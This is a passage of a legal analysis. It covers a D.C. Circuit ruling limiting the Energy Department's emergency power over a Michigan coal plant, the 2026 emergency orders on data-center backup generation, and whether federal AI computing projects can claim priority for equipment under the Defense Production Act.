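The D.C. Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling on December 4 (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). Under federal appellate rules, the mandate that puts a ruling into force normally issues seven days after such a refusal, unless a court delays it. The Department has until March 4, 2027, 90 days after the refusal, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

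The Campbell plant stayed open after the ruling. The order that was struck down had expired in August 2025, and Consumers Energy said after the decision that it would keep obeying the order then in force. The Department issued a seventh order, number 202-26-51, while its rehearing request was still pending. That order took effect on November 15, 2026.

The Vanguard USA reported that the Department said the emergency conditions that led to its original order persisted. The Department cited a joint report by FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies on the cold weather of early 2026, including Winter Storm Fern. Its announcement did not mention the court's ruling.

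Evidence from a real storm is more specific than a five-year forecast, and the new order covers the winter months. But to satisfy the Michigan test, the Department would have to show that this region faces a serious risk this winter and that Michigan will not deal with it in time. MISO's 2026 auction is evidence against such a risk, because it showed enough supply to meet demand and reserve requirements through spring 2027. The seventh order looks vulnerable unless the Department has stronger evidence about conditions in Michigan.

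The decision may also affect other retained plants. The D.C. Circuit had put the cases about them on hold until it decided this one, and they raise similar arguments. The Federal Power Act lets challengers file in the D.C. Circuit wherever the plant is, so that court's reading of "emergency" can apply to orders across the country even if another appeals court disagrees.

### The national energy emergency

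President Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 on January 20, 2025, and told agencies to use their emergency powers to increase energy production. A section 202(c) order does not need such a declaration, because the statute lets the Secretary of Energy determine whether an emergency exists. The Department issued emergency orders for decades without a presidential declaration.

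A national emergency declaration matters more for other laws than for section 202(c). The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs powers that Congress has made available only during a national emergency. A proclamation has legal effect under that act only if the President specifies which provisions of law he or other officials will use, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it sooner. A Justice Department opinion, *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration*, deals with laws that leave the need for a declaration unclear. Section 202(c) raises less doubt because it refers only to "an emergency", which can be local, and says who must determine that one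 exists.

In April 2025, the President tried to connect the national declaration to individual plants through Executive Order 14262, a directive on retaining critical plants. The order also directed the Secretary to prevent any unit above 50 MW from leaving the grid. The Department of Energy describes its July 2025 forecast as part of the same effort, which includes guiding action under section 202(c). *The President and the Power Grid* describes such measures as part of a broader shift of control over the grid from expert agencies to the President.

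The Michigan ruling leaves the national declaration in place but greatly limits its use for section 202(c). The President can direct the Secretary to look for emergencies, but the Secretary must still prove each one with facts about the place he wants to regulate. A policy of keeping every plant above 50 MW open cannot meet that requirement, because many closures will cause no urgent risk.

### Whether AI demand could be an emergency

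Data centers have raised demand quickly, but their growth may not be the "sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" that the statute mentions. A large data center takes time to build and usually waits years for a connection, so utilities and regulators learn of it long before it draws power. They can delay the connection, require new generation first, or offer interruptible service.

The Department's scenario for 2030 included weeks of shortages in Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia as power plants closed and data centers expanded, according to E&E News' *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid*. But the Department expected grid operators to refuse growth that would endanger the system. If they can prevent the shortages that way, the Secretary will struggle to show that only he can act.

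The fact that everyone saw the demand coming does not settle the matter, as the court's nuclear example makes clear. These are the likely results under its test:

| Situation | Must someone act now? | Could others deal with it? | Emergency under the ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a regional shortage in 2030 caused by AI growth | Usually not | Yes, through planning | Very unlikely |
| Data center due to connect next summer, with too little generation to serve it | Possibly | Yes, by delaying it or making its service interruptible | Unlikely |
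| Plant needed for existing users will close for good next month, and the state has refused to address a documented shortage | Yes | They could, but will not | Likely |
| Heat wave leaves the operator short tomorrow, partly because of data centers | Yes | Not in time | Very likely |

The Department has its best chance of justifying a section 202(c) order in a multistate region such as PJM. Data centers in Virginia can use up PJM's spare capacity and leave Maryland or New Jersey short, and neither of those states can limit connections in Virginia. The Michigan test depends on whether the responsible state has failed to act, which is easy to apply to a Michigan utility with a Michigan plan. In PJM, the Secretary could argue that no single state can solve the problem, but he would still have to show that PJM and FERC could not solve it in time.

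A power shortage that idles one federal AI computing site may set back an important program without endangering the grid, so it would probably not meet the court's definition of an emergency as a "grid-reliability risk". But the court also described section 202(c) as covering "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply". A government lawyer could argue that a serious setback to national defense is such a harm, and point out that Congress had wartime power shortages in mind in 1935.

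That argument would be stronger if an unexpected military need had created the demand. If the government chose the site and the opening date, it would have trouble calling the shortage sudden. It would also have to explain why it could not build its own power supply, contract for one or move the work elsewhere.

### Whether the war trigger needs a declared war

In the Michigan ruling, the court interpreted "emergency" but did not decide what counts as a war. A Secretary who could not meet the court's test for an emergency might therefore invoke the war trigger, which covers "any war in which the United States is engaged" and does not mention Congress or a declaration.

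Other statutes specifically require a declared war. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 refers to "a declared war", and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives the President extra surveillance powers for 15 days after "a declaration of war by the Congress". In *Bas v. Tingy* (1800), the Supreme Court treated undeclared naval fighting with France as a limited kind of war. These examples support reading section 202(c) to cover real wars whether or not Congress has declared them.

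Other examples support a stricter reading. In *United States v. Averette* (1970), the highest military court held that a law allowing courts-martial of some civilians "in time of war" applied only in a declared war, and so did not cover a civilian contractor in Vietnam. In 2008 Congress amended a law that extends the time for prosecuting certain frauds when the country "is at war". The amendment added conflicts that Congress had authorized without declaring war, which suggests some doubt about whether "war" alone covered them.

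The text favors the broader reading, since *Averette* rested largely on the danger of trying civilians in military courts. A judge might still hesitate to let every military operation trigger a power over the domestic grid. The 1935 Senate report's phrase "wartime shocks" suggests a war large enough to disrupt electricity supply or demand, which a brief air campaign might not do.

It is unclear whether the 2026 conflict with Iran counts as a "war" under section 202(c). Congress last declared war in 1942, so the conflict would not count if the section requires a declaration. If "war" has its ordinary meaning, the Department could argue that sustained fighting with Iran qualifies, at least while it continues. The Department based the Campbell orders on a finding of emergency, so they do not help answer the question.

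Because the wartime power lasts only for the "continuance" of a war, it also matters when the war ends. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court accepted that the war with Germany still legally continued three years after the German surrender, because Congress and the President had not ended it. A declared war could therefore keep section 202(c) available long after the fighting stopped. An undeclared war may have no formal end, and a court would have to judge from events whether it was continuing.

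Even during a war, the Secretary may order only temporary measures that, in his judgment, "best meet the emergency". The Department could argue that the war is itself the emergency, which would leave it wide discretion. Opponents could answer that the order must still address a real electricity problem. A court that agreed with the opponents would want evidence connecting the order to the war, which the government could provide more easily for a computing site that supports military operations than for a general AI research program.

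## The 2026 emergency orders to data centers

In January 2026 the Department of Energy began applying section 202(c) to the backup generators that large electricity users keep on site. On January 22, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to offer the country's grid operators emergency orders covering these generators. ERCOT applied for one two days later and received the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) the same evening. According to the Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an advocacy group, the Department had never issued such an order before.

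These orders can make a private data center stop using grid power, which is the closest current practice comes to diverting electricity away from one. But they apply only to sites that can supply their own power, and they give no one a claim to the grid power those sites stop using.

The Department of Energy lists 20 orders and extensions covering backup generation between January and mid-November 2026. Three of them went to the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains.

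| Recipient | Orders and extensions | Dates in force, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 9 | January 26–February 2; May 18–20; June 30–July 7; July 14–21; September 1–8; September 17–18; October 13–16 |
| Duke Energy in the Carolinas | 4 | January 26–February 3; September 3–8; September 18–21 |
| SPP | 3 | July 20–21; July 26–August 10 |
| Public power bodies in Florida | 3 | January 31–February 3 or 6 |
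| ERCOT | 1 | January 24–27 |

Since mid-July, every one of these orders has also covered specified power plants on the grid itself.

### From application to expiry

On May 17, PJM told the Secretary that an early heat wave had pushed temperatures into the nineties in parts of its region. It had already called back as many power plants and lines as it could from maintenance, but still expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak. The Secretary signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) to PJM on May 18.

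He first had to find that an emergency existed. He cited a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of electricity and power plants, and limited the finding to PJM's region from May 18 to May 20. His January findings were much broader. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), issued to PJM during Winter Storm Fern, declared an emergency "this winter across the continental United States". The May finding would be easier to defend under the test the D.C. Circuit later set in the Michigan case, because it concerned particular weather in one region over three days.

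The May order covers backup generation at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. It expressly includes "hyperscaler" facilities, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and AI companies. It applies to diesel generators, batteries and other sources, whether or not they can synchronize with the grid.

The order sets no minimum size, and operators have handled this differently. PJM's June application, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), counted sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW at each connection point. In Texas, the Department gave ERCOT the names of data centers subject to the January order. Any other business with at least 1 MW of backup generation could opt in, according to ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026). Businesses that opted in had to obey ERCOT's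 instructions, as the named data centers did.

Backup generation that serves a "critical reliability or backup need" is exempt. The order's examples include generators at defense and homeland security sites, hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and natural gas pipelines. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) treats the exemption as a question of fact for each generator, so a commercial data center that hosts a 911 system might be able to claim the exemption for some of its equipment. A military AI site would probably be exempt as a defense facility. A civilian agency's AI site would have to show that it was similar to the facilities listed in the order.

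An operator may call on the generators only as a last resort before it declares a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert, or during one. PJM wrote a procedure for this in January:

1. PJM declares a level 1 alert, normally a day ahead, and notifies the Department.
2. At level 2, it calls on customers who have agreed to reduce demand and appeals to the public to save power.
3. It deploys every other resource it has, but does not yet lower the grid's voltage to reduce demand, because it counts that step toward its reserves.
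4. It warns transmission owners that it may need backup generation, and then tells them to have it switched on.
5. If that is not enough, it declares level 3 and prepares to shed load.

In a fast-moving emergency, PJM can take several of these steps at once. ERCOT has a slightly different threshold. The Department amended its order on January 25 to require ERCOT to use all its available market services first, except those that keep the grid's frequency steady.

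PJM tells the transmission owners how much relief it needs, and they work with local utilities and retail suppliers to notify each data center through its usual account representative. In June, PJM added the procedure to its operating manual, with a target of 15 minutes for bringing the generators online. ERCOT, by contrast, planned to email each site directly, and a site had no duty to switch until it received that email.

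A data center that gets the instruction must move its load onto its own generators, but it does not have to send power to the grid. In Texas, a generator without ERCOT's approval to synchronize could not legally send power to the grid, so its owner could comply only by disconnecting some load from the grid and supplying it on site. When the alert ends, the order allows time to shut down the generators in an orderly way. PJM wants each site to coordinate its return to the grid with the transmission owner. PJM has one day to send the Department a list of the generators it told to run.

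Air-pollution rules normally restrict how long these generators can run. Federal rules, for example, allow emergency engines 50 hours of non-emergency use. The Environmental Protection Agency announced in January that hours run under the Secretary's orders would not count toward that limit. The Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026) reached the same conclusion about permit limits on hours, fuel and emissions, after the power company NRG asked about its own plants. Some operators wanted the orders mainly for this relief. In its application for the department's *Order No. 202-26-07* (2026), Duke asked for permission to run certain backup units at full output "notwithstanding air emissions or other permit limitations".

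The January orders still required owners to pay emissions fees and buy any necessary allowances. The May and June orders to PJM omitted that requirement but did not expressly cancel the fees.

None of the orders provides federal money for fuel or lost computing time. The orders state that "rate recovery is available" under section 202(c) and direct the affected parties to file any necessary rate changes with FERC. A data center would therefore have to buy its own diesel and then argue that the statute's payment terms cover a retail customer. It could not rely on the order to recover the cost by selling its generators' availability in PJM's capacity market, because the order bars anyone from treating them as a capacity resource.

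The May order expired just before midnight on May 20. An operator that wants more time has to ask before the deadline. PJM did so in July, and the Department extended its authority from July 3 to July 7.

### What the orders achieve

When a data center switches to its own generators, the grid power it was using becomes available to everyone still connected. Suppose PJM is 500 MW short on a hot evening and data centers drawing 700 MW switch over. The shortage ends, no household loses power, and PJM has 200 MW left as extra reserves. The order does not assign any of the 700 MW to a particular user. PJM said in its June application that it aimed to avoid cutting off residential customers.

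PJM warned in the same application that it might not be able to import enough power into the area around Baltimore, Washington and Dominion's territory in Virginia, so it asked for authority to act in a local emergency as well as a region-wide one.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. That is about a fifth of the 162.9 GW peak that PJM forecast for July 2, but PJM could use only the capacity in its region. Some of the generators may be at exempt sites, and the rest can run only as long as their owners can get fuel.

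### What operators have done with the authority

PJM and SPP had not used the authority as of July (Spotlight PA, 2026). PJM came closest early that month, when demand on its system set a record. It warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, but it met the peak without ordering them to do so. Ari Peskoe, who studies electricity law at Harvard, told Spotlight PA that the orders were "probably a win-win" because running the generators may cost data centers money but helps avoid outages.

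The Department issued five more of these orders in September and October. PJM requested its October order during an unusually warm spell that coincided with planned maintenance, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Operators now seem to request these orders as a precaution when they expect power supply to be tight that week, whether or not the weather is extreme.

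The one reported use was in Florida, where backup generation ran in February under three emergency orders, according to the Department of Energy's May announcement. The Department's list describes those orders as allowing local power agencies to run certain units at full output and does not mention data centers. The orders are therefore weak evidence that an operator can make a private data center leave the grid.

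If many data centers switch to backup power at once, the grid loses a large load within seconds. Power plants are then producing too much, and the grid's voltage and frequency can rise. On July 10, 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power at once, and NERC later reviewed the event. A grid operator that plans a switch can stagger it and prepare power plants, which is one reason for PJM to want advance warnings and a coordinated return to the grid.

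### Whether section 202(c) reaches the final user

Each order is addressed to a grid operator or utility, but the May order also directs the "backup generation resources" to comply and "requires" them to run. The Department thus claims authority over retail customers that own generators. That claim has a reasonable basis, because the statute covers the generation of electricity and the Department's rules apply to companies that own generating facilities.

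The Department of Energy's dockets for the first ERCOT order (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026) and PJM's January order list no filings from data center owners. Owners have had little reason to sue while grid operators have not directed them to act under the orders.

A data center without backup generators is a harder case because it cannot generate electricity. The Secretary would need to rely on a different part of the clause, probably his power to require the "delivery" of electricity. The government could argue that a power to require delivery of scarce electricity implies a power to withhold it, and that the clause is not limited to wholesale sales.

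The statute's wording does not fit that argument well. Connecting, generating, delivering, interchanging and transmitting electricity all involve producing or moving it, and cutting off a customer does neither. In its January, May and June orders, the Department likewise described section 202(c) as a power to authorize "the operation of generation, delivery, and transmission resources", which do not include a data center that only consumes electricity.

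In its June application, PJM asked the Department of Energy to make clear in its order that utilities could carry it out by lawful means, "including by disconnecting large loads from utility source powers". The department's *Order No. 202-26-33* (2026) quotes this request in its background section, but the Secretary left it out of the paragraphs that have legal force. In its July application, PJM (2026) asked only for "lawful actions" to help customers bring their generators online, and it used the same wording in September.

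The Secretary may have omitted the phrase because he doubted that he had the power, or because he thought utilities could already disconnect customers under their own terms of service. Even PJM's June wording applied to sites with backup power, which would have kept computing after the utility disconnected them. Neither that wording nor the resulting order is a precedent for shutting down a site that has no other source of power.

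ERCOT interpreted its order even more narrowly. In its notice, it told customers that an instruction to switch would bind only the data center, and that the local utility would not have to do anything if the data center ignored it. The order contains no penalty for refusing, so the government would have to rely on the general enforcement provisions of the Federal Power Act, which would be of little use during an emergency lasting a few hours.

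State control of retail service is the other main obstacle. In October, FERC cited it as one reason for rejecting PJM's curtailment plan, even though the plan offered data centers a benefit in return. According to T&D World, new data centers that accepted curtailment before a grid emergency could have connected without matching capacity.

The government could answer that FERC was applying its ordinary powers, while section 202(c) is an emergency power that already extends beyond them, as the orders to ERCOT show. It could also cite the Supreme Court's 2016 decision on demand response, which allowed a federal rule to affect how much electricity retail customers use, though those customers chose to use less in exchange for payment. The D.C. Circuit's description of section 202(c) as a last-resort backstop to state planning also makes it harder to read an unstated power over retail customers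 into the clause.

The better reading is that the Secretary can require a data center to run generators it already has, but cannot directly order one without generators to shut down. If he instead ordered a utility to deliver power elsewhere, the data center might still lose its supply, but the utility's plan and the state's rules would govern the cutoff.

### Who ranks users when load is shed

In a severe shortage, transmission owners and local utilities can cut off a data center without a federal order. The grid operator decides how much load to cut, and the owners and utilities choose which circuits to disconnect under their own plans, sparing critical loads where they can.

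PJM kept this division of labor even in the plan that FERC rejected, which targeted data centers specifically. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*, PJM would have limited the cuts to the size of the actual shortage and set an amount for each zone. Transmission owners and local utilities would then have worked with the states to choose which customers to cut.

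FERC approved PJM's proposal for a registry of users that need 50 MW or more. It will record each site's location, its capacity supply and how quickly its demand will grow. The Department of Energy would need much the same information to write an order aimed at particular data centers, though the registry does not rank users.

Agreeing to run its backup generators does not protect a site from load shedding. ERCOT warned its customers that transmission operators could still disconnect enrolled sites at level 3. This makes little immediate difference to a site already running entirely on its own generators, since it is not drawing power from the grid.

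Texas has gone further than most states by putting rules for large users into statute. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, generally applies to sites with at least 75 MW of demand. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility curtail them when the grid is shedding firm load, with exceptions for certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. The law also lets ERCOT direct utilities to require large sites with backup generation to run it or reduce their consumption in an emergency. This emergency power resembles the one the Department gave ERCOT in January, but it rests on the state's authority over retail service rather than on section 202(c).

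The Texas law makes it technically easier to isolate a private data center, but it does not let the Energy Secretary decide when to do this or who should receive the power. A federal official who wanted to cut off a large site near Dallas would have a much simpler legal task if Texas agreed to use its own law.

None of these rules puts a government AI project ahead of other users. The exemptions in the 2026 orders come closest, because they treat defense facilities differently from commercial data centers. But they only keep an operator from calling on a defense site's backup generators. They do not reserve grid power for the site or stop a utility from disconnecting it.

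### Sending the freed power to a federal site

The Secretary could try to divert electricity by combining two orders. The first would make private data centers run on backup generation, as in 2026. The second would require a utility to deliver the freed power to a named federal computing site, much as the wartime orders of 1941 required deliveries to particular aluminum plants. None of the 2026 orders combines the two steps.

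Timing is the main difficulty. Under the 2026 orders, operators can call on backup generators only when they are shedding load or about to, which is when everyone else needs the freed power. In the earlier example, data centers gave up 700 MW to cover a 500 MW shortage. If a new federal site then began drawing 500 MW, it would use up the 200 MW of extra reserves, and PJM would have to cut off 300 MW of other load. The Secretary would have to explain why this was the best way to meet an emergency he had declared to prevent blackouts.

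He could instead write an order that lets operators call on the generators before the region is short of power. But he would then lose the justification for the existing orders, and would have to show that the federal site's lack of electricity was itself an emergency, which the Michigan ruling makes difficult.

Backup generation is also a poor long-term source of power. The longest continuous authority in 2026, for SPP, lasted 16 days including its extension, and it never required any site to run its generators for the whole period. A large AI training run can take months. To stay off the grid that long, data centers would need repeated fuel deliveries, and they would have no backup if their own generators broke down. The Secretary could use such orders to help a federal site through a brief power shortage, but not to supply it permanently.

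A federal site that is already connected to the grid has a stronger case. If a utility was about to cut it off, the Secretary could order the utility to keep delivering power, at least enough for work that the site could not safely interrupt. This would add no new load, but the utility would still have to cut the same amount elsewhere. A private data center with working generators would be the obvious candidate because it could keep computing on its own power.

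## Which projects count as national defense under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act governs contracts and industrial goods more than the hourly operation of the grid. Even without a war or an emergency, the President can use the Act's Title I priority and allocation powers when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A federal AI project can therefore use Title I to get gas turbines sooner only if the project, or the power plant it needs, counts as national defense.

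### A law from the Korean War

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. It originally had seven titles. After the war, Congress let four lapse, including those granting powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee.

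Congress has kept Titles I, III and VII. Title III lets the government expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies, so it could help a manufacturer build more turbines without taking one from a private buyer. Title VII contains the Act's definitions and expiry date, along with powers such as gathering information from companies.

The definition in Title VII covers:

- military and energy programs that involve production or construction
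- aid to other countries, if it is military or supports critical infrastructure
- homeland security, space and stockpiling
- any activity "directly related" to these
- emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster law, the Stafford Act
- the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure

The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would badly damage national security, which includes economic security and public health.

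The 1950 definition of national defense focused on the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories now belong to the Department of Energy. A later version covered "atomic energy" production, which Congress eventually broadened to energy in general. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, links the wider definition to a rethinking of national security after the Cold War. Congress last changed the definition in 2009, when it added homeland security, along with critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations.

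The definition mentions energy but not artificial intelligence or computing. A program to build gas-fired power plants is energy construction whatever the electricity is for, so the government could seek a turbine for an AI campus without proving that the AI work itself is national defense. But a private data center's power plant also produces energy, and the definition does not rank one plant above the other. Officials would still have to explain why giving the turbine to the federal plant promoted national defense.

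### Who makes the written finding

President Obama delegated most of the Title I powers to cabinet secretaries in Executive Order 13603 (2012). They can use these powers only for programs that a designated secretary has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The secretary who makes this finding depends on the type of program:

| Who makes the finding | Programs covered |
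|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Military production and construction, military assistance to foreign nations, military use of civil transportation, defense stockpiles, space |
| Secretary of Energy or Secretary of the Interior | Energy production and construction, distribution and use |
| Secretary of Homeland Security | All other national defense programs, including civil defense and continuity of government |

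The first two categories also include directly related activities. *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), a White House order, gave the Interior Secretary this authority on September 8, 2026. Either secretary may now act on energy without the other. If they disagree about who has authority over a resource, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. The National Security Council also takes part when the matter involves defense infrastructure or military operations.

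The Act covers energy "production or construction" and directly related activities. The executive order's energy category includes the word "use", but an executive order cannot widen a statute. The Energy Secretary therefore could not approve a data center just because it uses a lot of electricity. The project would need a stronger connection to energy, such as research that helps to design reactors.

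A secretary who finds that a program qualifies does not gain power over everything the program needs. The Energy and Interior Secretaries handle energy itself, while the Commerce Secretary handles most industrial equipment, including turbines and transformers. An Energy Department project would therefore usually obtain its turbines through the Commerce Department's priority system.

A separate clause of Title I lets the President prioritize or allocate equipment and services to increase domestic energy supplies, after making findings specific to that clause. Executive Order 13603 gave much of that authority to the Commerce Secretary. In March 2026, President Trump let the Energy Secretary use it directly as well, according to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026). The September order added the Interior Secretary. An energy official who wants turbines for a new power plant can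 now use this clause without relying on another department.

### A weapons laboratory, a science platform and a joint project

An AI system that helps a national laboratory design or maintain nuclear weapons easily fits the definition of national defense. The Defense Secretary could find that it supports military production. Electricity for the laboratory can be part of the same program, and Congress already funds some of it as weapons work. The stopgap funding law of September 2026, as published on govinfo, protected a contract to expand electrical capacity at Los Alamos, which it listed under the Energy Department's weapons activities.

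The finding would be harder to defend if weapons work were a small part of the project. Suppose a laboratory planned a 500 MW computing campus and needed 50 MW for weapons simulations. The Secretary could easily justify the 50 MW, and perhaps some spare capacity for urgent work. He would have to show what the other computing contributed to the weapons program to include the remaining 450 MW.

The Genesis Mission is a more general science program. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. Its subjects include nuclear fission and fusion, critical materials, biotechnology, quantum science, semiconductors and manufacturing. The order lists national security among its aims but does not contain the written finding that Title I requires.

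Parts of the Genesis Mission would qualify more easily than the whole. The Energy Secretary could argue that AI research for a reactor the government is building directly supports energy construction. Work on nuclear weapons would fall under the military category. A biology project with no link to defense or disaster preparedness would fit neither the energy nor the military category, so the Homeland Security Secretary would have to find another part of the definition that covers it. The government would have a stronger case if it made separate findings for particular uses and sized its equipment orders to match.

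A joint project with foreign governments could qualify under the words "assistance to any foreign nation". If the United States supplied an AI system to an ally's armed forces, the Defense Secretary could make the finding. Civilian assistance would have to involve critical infrastructure, as when an AI system helps defend an ally's power grid against cyberattacks. The Act defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States, so officials might have to explain how a failure of the ally's grid would harm the United States.

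A shared research campus is less clearly assistance, especially if each government pays for its own part of the computing. The United States could more easily argue that the project qualifies by relying on its own military or energy work at the site. A treaty or partnership agreement could document the project's purpose but would not by itself make the project national defense under the Act.

### AI sites on Energy Department land

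In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It planned to work with private developers. A company that leases land at one of these sites can run an ordinary commercial data center there, so location alone does not determine whether the project counts as national defense.

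Executive Order 14299, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to promote advanced nuclear reactors, directs the Energy Secretary to start the process of designating AI data centers as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The directive applies to data centers located at Energy Department facilities or operated in coordination with them.

That term comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which deals with attacks on the grid and other grid security emergencies. To designate a facility, the Secretary must find that it is critical to the defense of the United States and vulnerable to losing electricity from an outside supplier. Once the facility is designated, the section's protection can extend to the outside electrical equipment that serves it.

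Designating a data center under section 215A would not give it priority for turbines, because the Defense Production Act requires a separate decision. But a careful finding that the site is critical to national defense would be useful evidence for a Title I finding, particularly if it identified the military work done there. A designation based only on the general importance of AI would provide little support for one.

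### How far the definition can stretch

Critics of the Act think presidents can count almost anything as national defense. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the law has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, quotes former Senator Phil Gramm calling the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law".

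Past practice supports the broad reading. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority-rated orders and contracts in about three months, including some for housing and electrical repairs. In 2020 the government used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. The Biden administration used Title I again in 2022 during a shortage of infant formula. Levin describes all three as uses outside defense.

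President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used the Act, relying on its information-gathering power to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A government lawyer could argue that if infant formula and AI model reports fell within the Act, a federal computing program with military users must too.

A lawyer could argue from the Act's text that a large AI system might help protect critical infrastructure by finding weaknesses in the software that runs it, and that "any directly related activity" could include the data center on which the system runs. Title I adds to the President's discretion by letting him use its powers when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate, and judges often hesitate to second-guess presidents on security.

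These arguments leave open who decides what "national defense" means. The word "deems" gives the President discretion to judge whether a contract would promote national defense, but it does not clearly let him define the term, since Congress provided its own definition. After *Loper Bright*, a court could interpret that definition independently and then defer to the President's judgment about a contract that fell within it.

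A court that did so would have good reasons to read the definition more narrowly. The word "directly" must exclude some activities. Protecting and restoring infrastructure usually means working on something that already exists, so the phrase doesn't easily describe building a new AI campus. If any program that strengthened the economy or advanced technology counted, Congress would have had little need to list energy, space and stockpiling separately.

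Congress has also kept adding to the list. A Senate bill, S. 3600, would add housing to the definition, and H.R. 7688, a House bill to renew the Act, would emphasize public health more. These proposals suggest that some lawmakers see limits in the current definition, although a bill is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. The emergency uses are also imperfect precedents for AI, because disaster repairs can fall under the definition's emergency preparedness language more easily than a long-term science program can.

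Challengers could also invoke the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance. An attempt to reserve most of the country's turbine production for a general AI program might raise that concern, though a few priority orders for a weapons laboratory probably would not.

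Courts have seldom had to decide the limits of the definition. Suppliers have less reason to sue because they are protected from liability for obeying a Title I order. A buyer whose turbine arrives late has more reason to challenge the finding, but would probably have to sue the government instead of the supplier.

The narrower reading is more convincing when applied to a general AI program, because the Act's definition lists particular kinds of work and does not include scientific or economic leadership. The choice of reading should make little difference to a project with a documented military or energy purpose. A court would be most likely to uphold a finding that named the program and explained why it needed the equipment.

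### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress had done so at least 53 times by early 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress missed the September 30, 2025 deadline, and the expiring powers lapsed until November 12, when President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that revived them through January 30, 2026. In December 2025, the annual defense authorization act extended them to September 30, 2026.

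The stopgap law that the President signed on September 2, 2026, extended them again, from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (section 2004 of the law's second part, in the text on govinfo). The Act therefore did not lapse at the end of September 2026 as it had a year earlier. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

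President Trump used the Act again in October, when he determined that domestic capacity to produce, refine and move petroleum was essential to national defense (Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026). He authorized purchases and other financial support under Title III. The decision shows how readily the administration treats energy supply as national defense, but it did not give any buyer priority.

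The power to issue new ratings ends on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass full-year funding, another stopgap or a mixture of the two. Funding the government does not automatically renew the Act, but any of these measures could also extend its expiry date.

A lapse does not cancel ratings already issued. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that, under the Act, its expiry does not affect the carrying out of earlier contracts and obligations. The section that protects companies from damages when they comply with an order does not expire. A turbine maker could therefore keep delivering a rated order first, even if that delayed a private customer.

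Agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse or add ratings to existing unrated ones. If a federal AI project received a valid rating for ten turbines on December 10, it would keep its place in the queue through a lapse that began two days later. If it needed five more during the lapse, it would have to buy them without priority. Haynes Boone argues that an agency may still be able to place new rated orders under a framework contract that it rated before the lapse.

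Congress can also reauthorize the Act retroactively after a lapse, as it did for the period from October 1990 to August 1991. A company deciding whether to obey a new order during a lapse could not count on Congress doing this again.

### How H.R. 7688 would change Title I

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the expiring powers through September 30, 2031, and put new conditions on some uses of Title I. Representative Warren Davidson introduced it with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

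The bill would remove the words "or appropriate" from Title I's main clause, so the President would have to consider a contract or allocation necessary to promote the national defense. That could matter for an AI project that could buy its turbines normally but wanted them a few months earlier. But the President would still decide what was necessary, and could argue that the delay itself harmed national defense.

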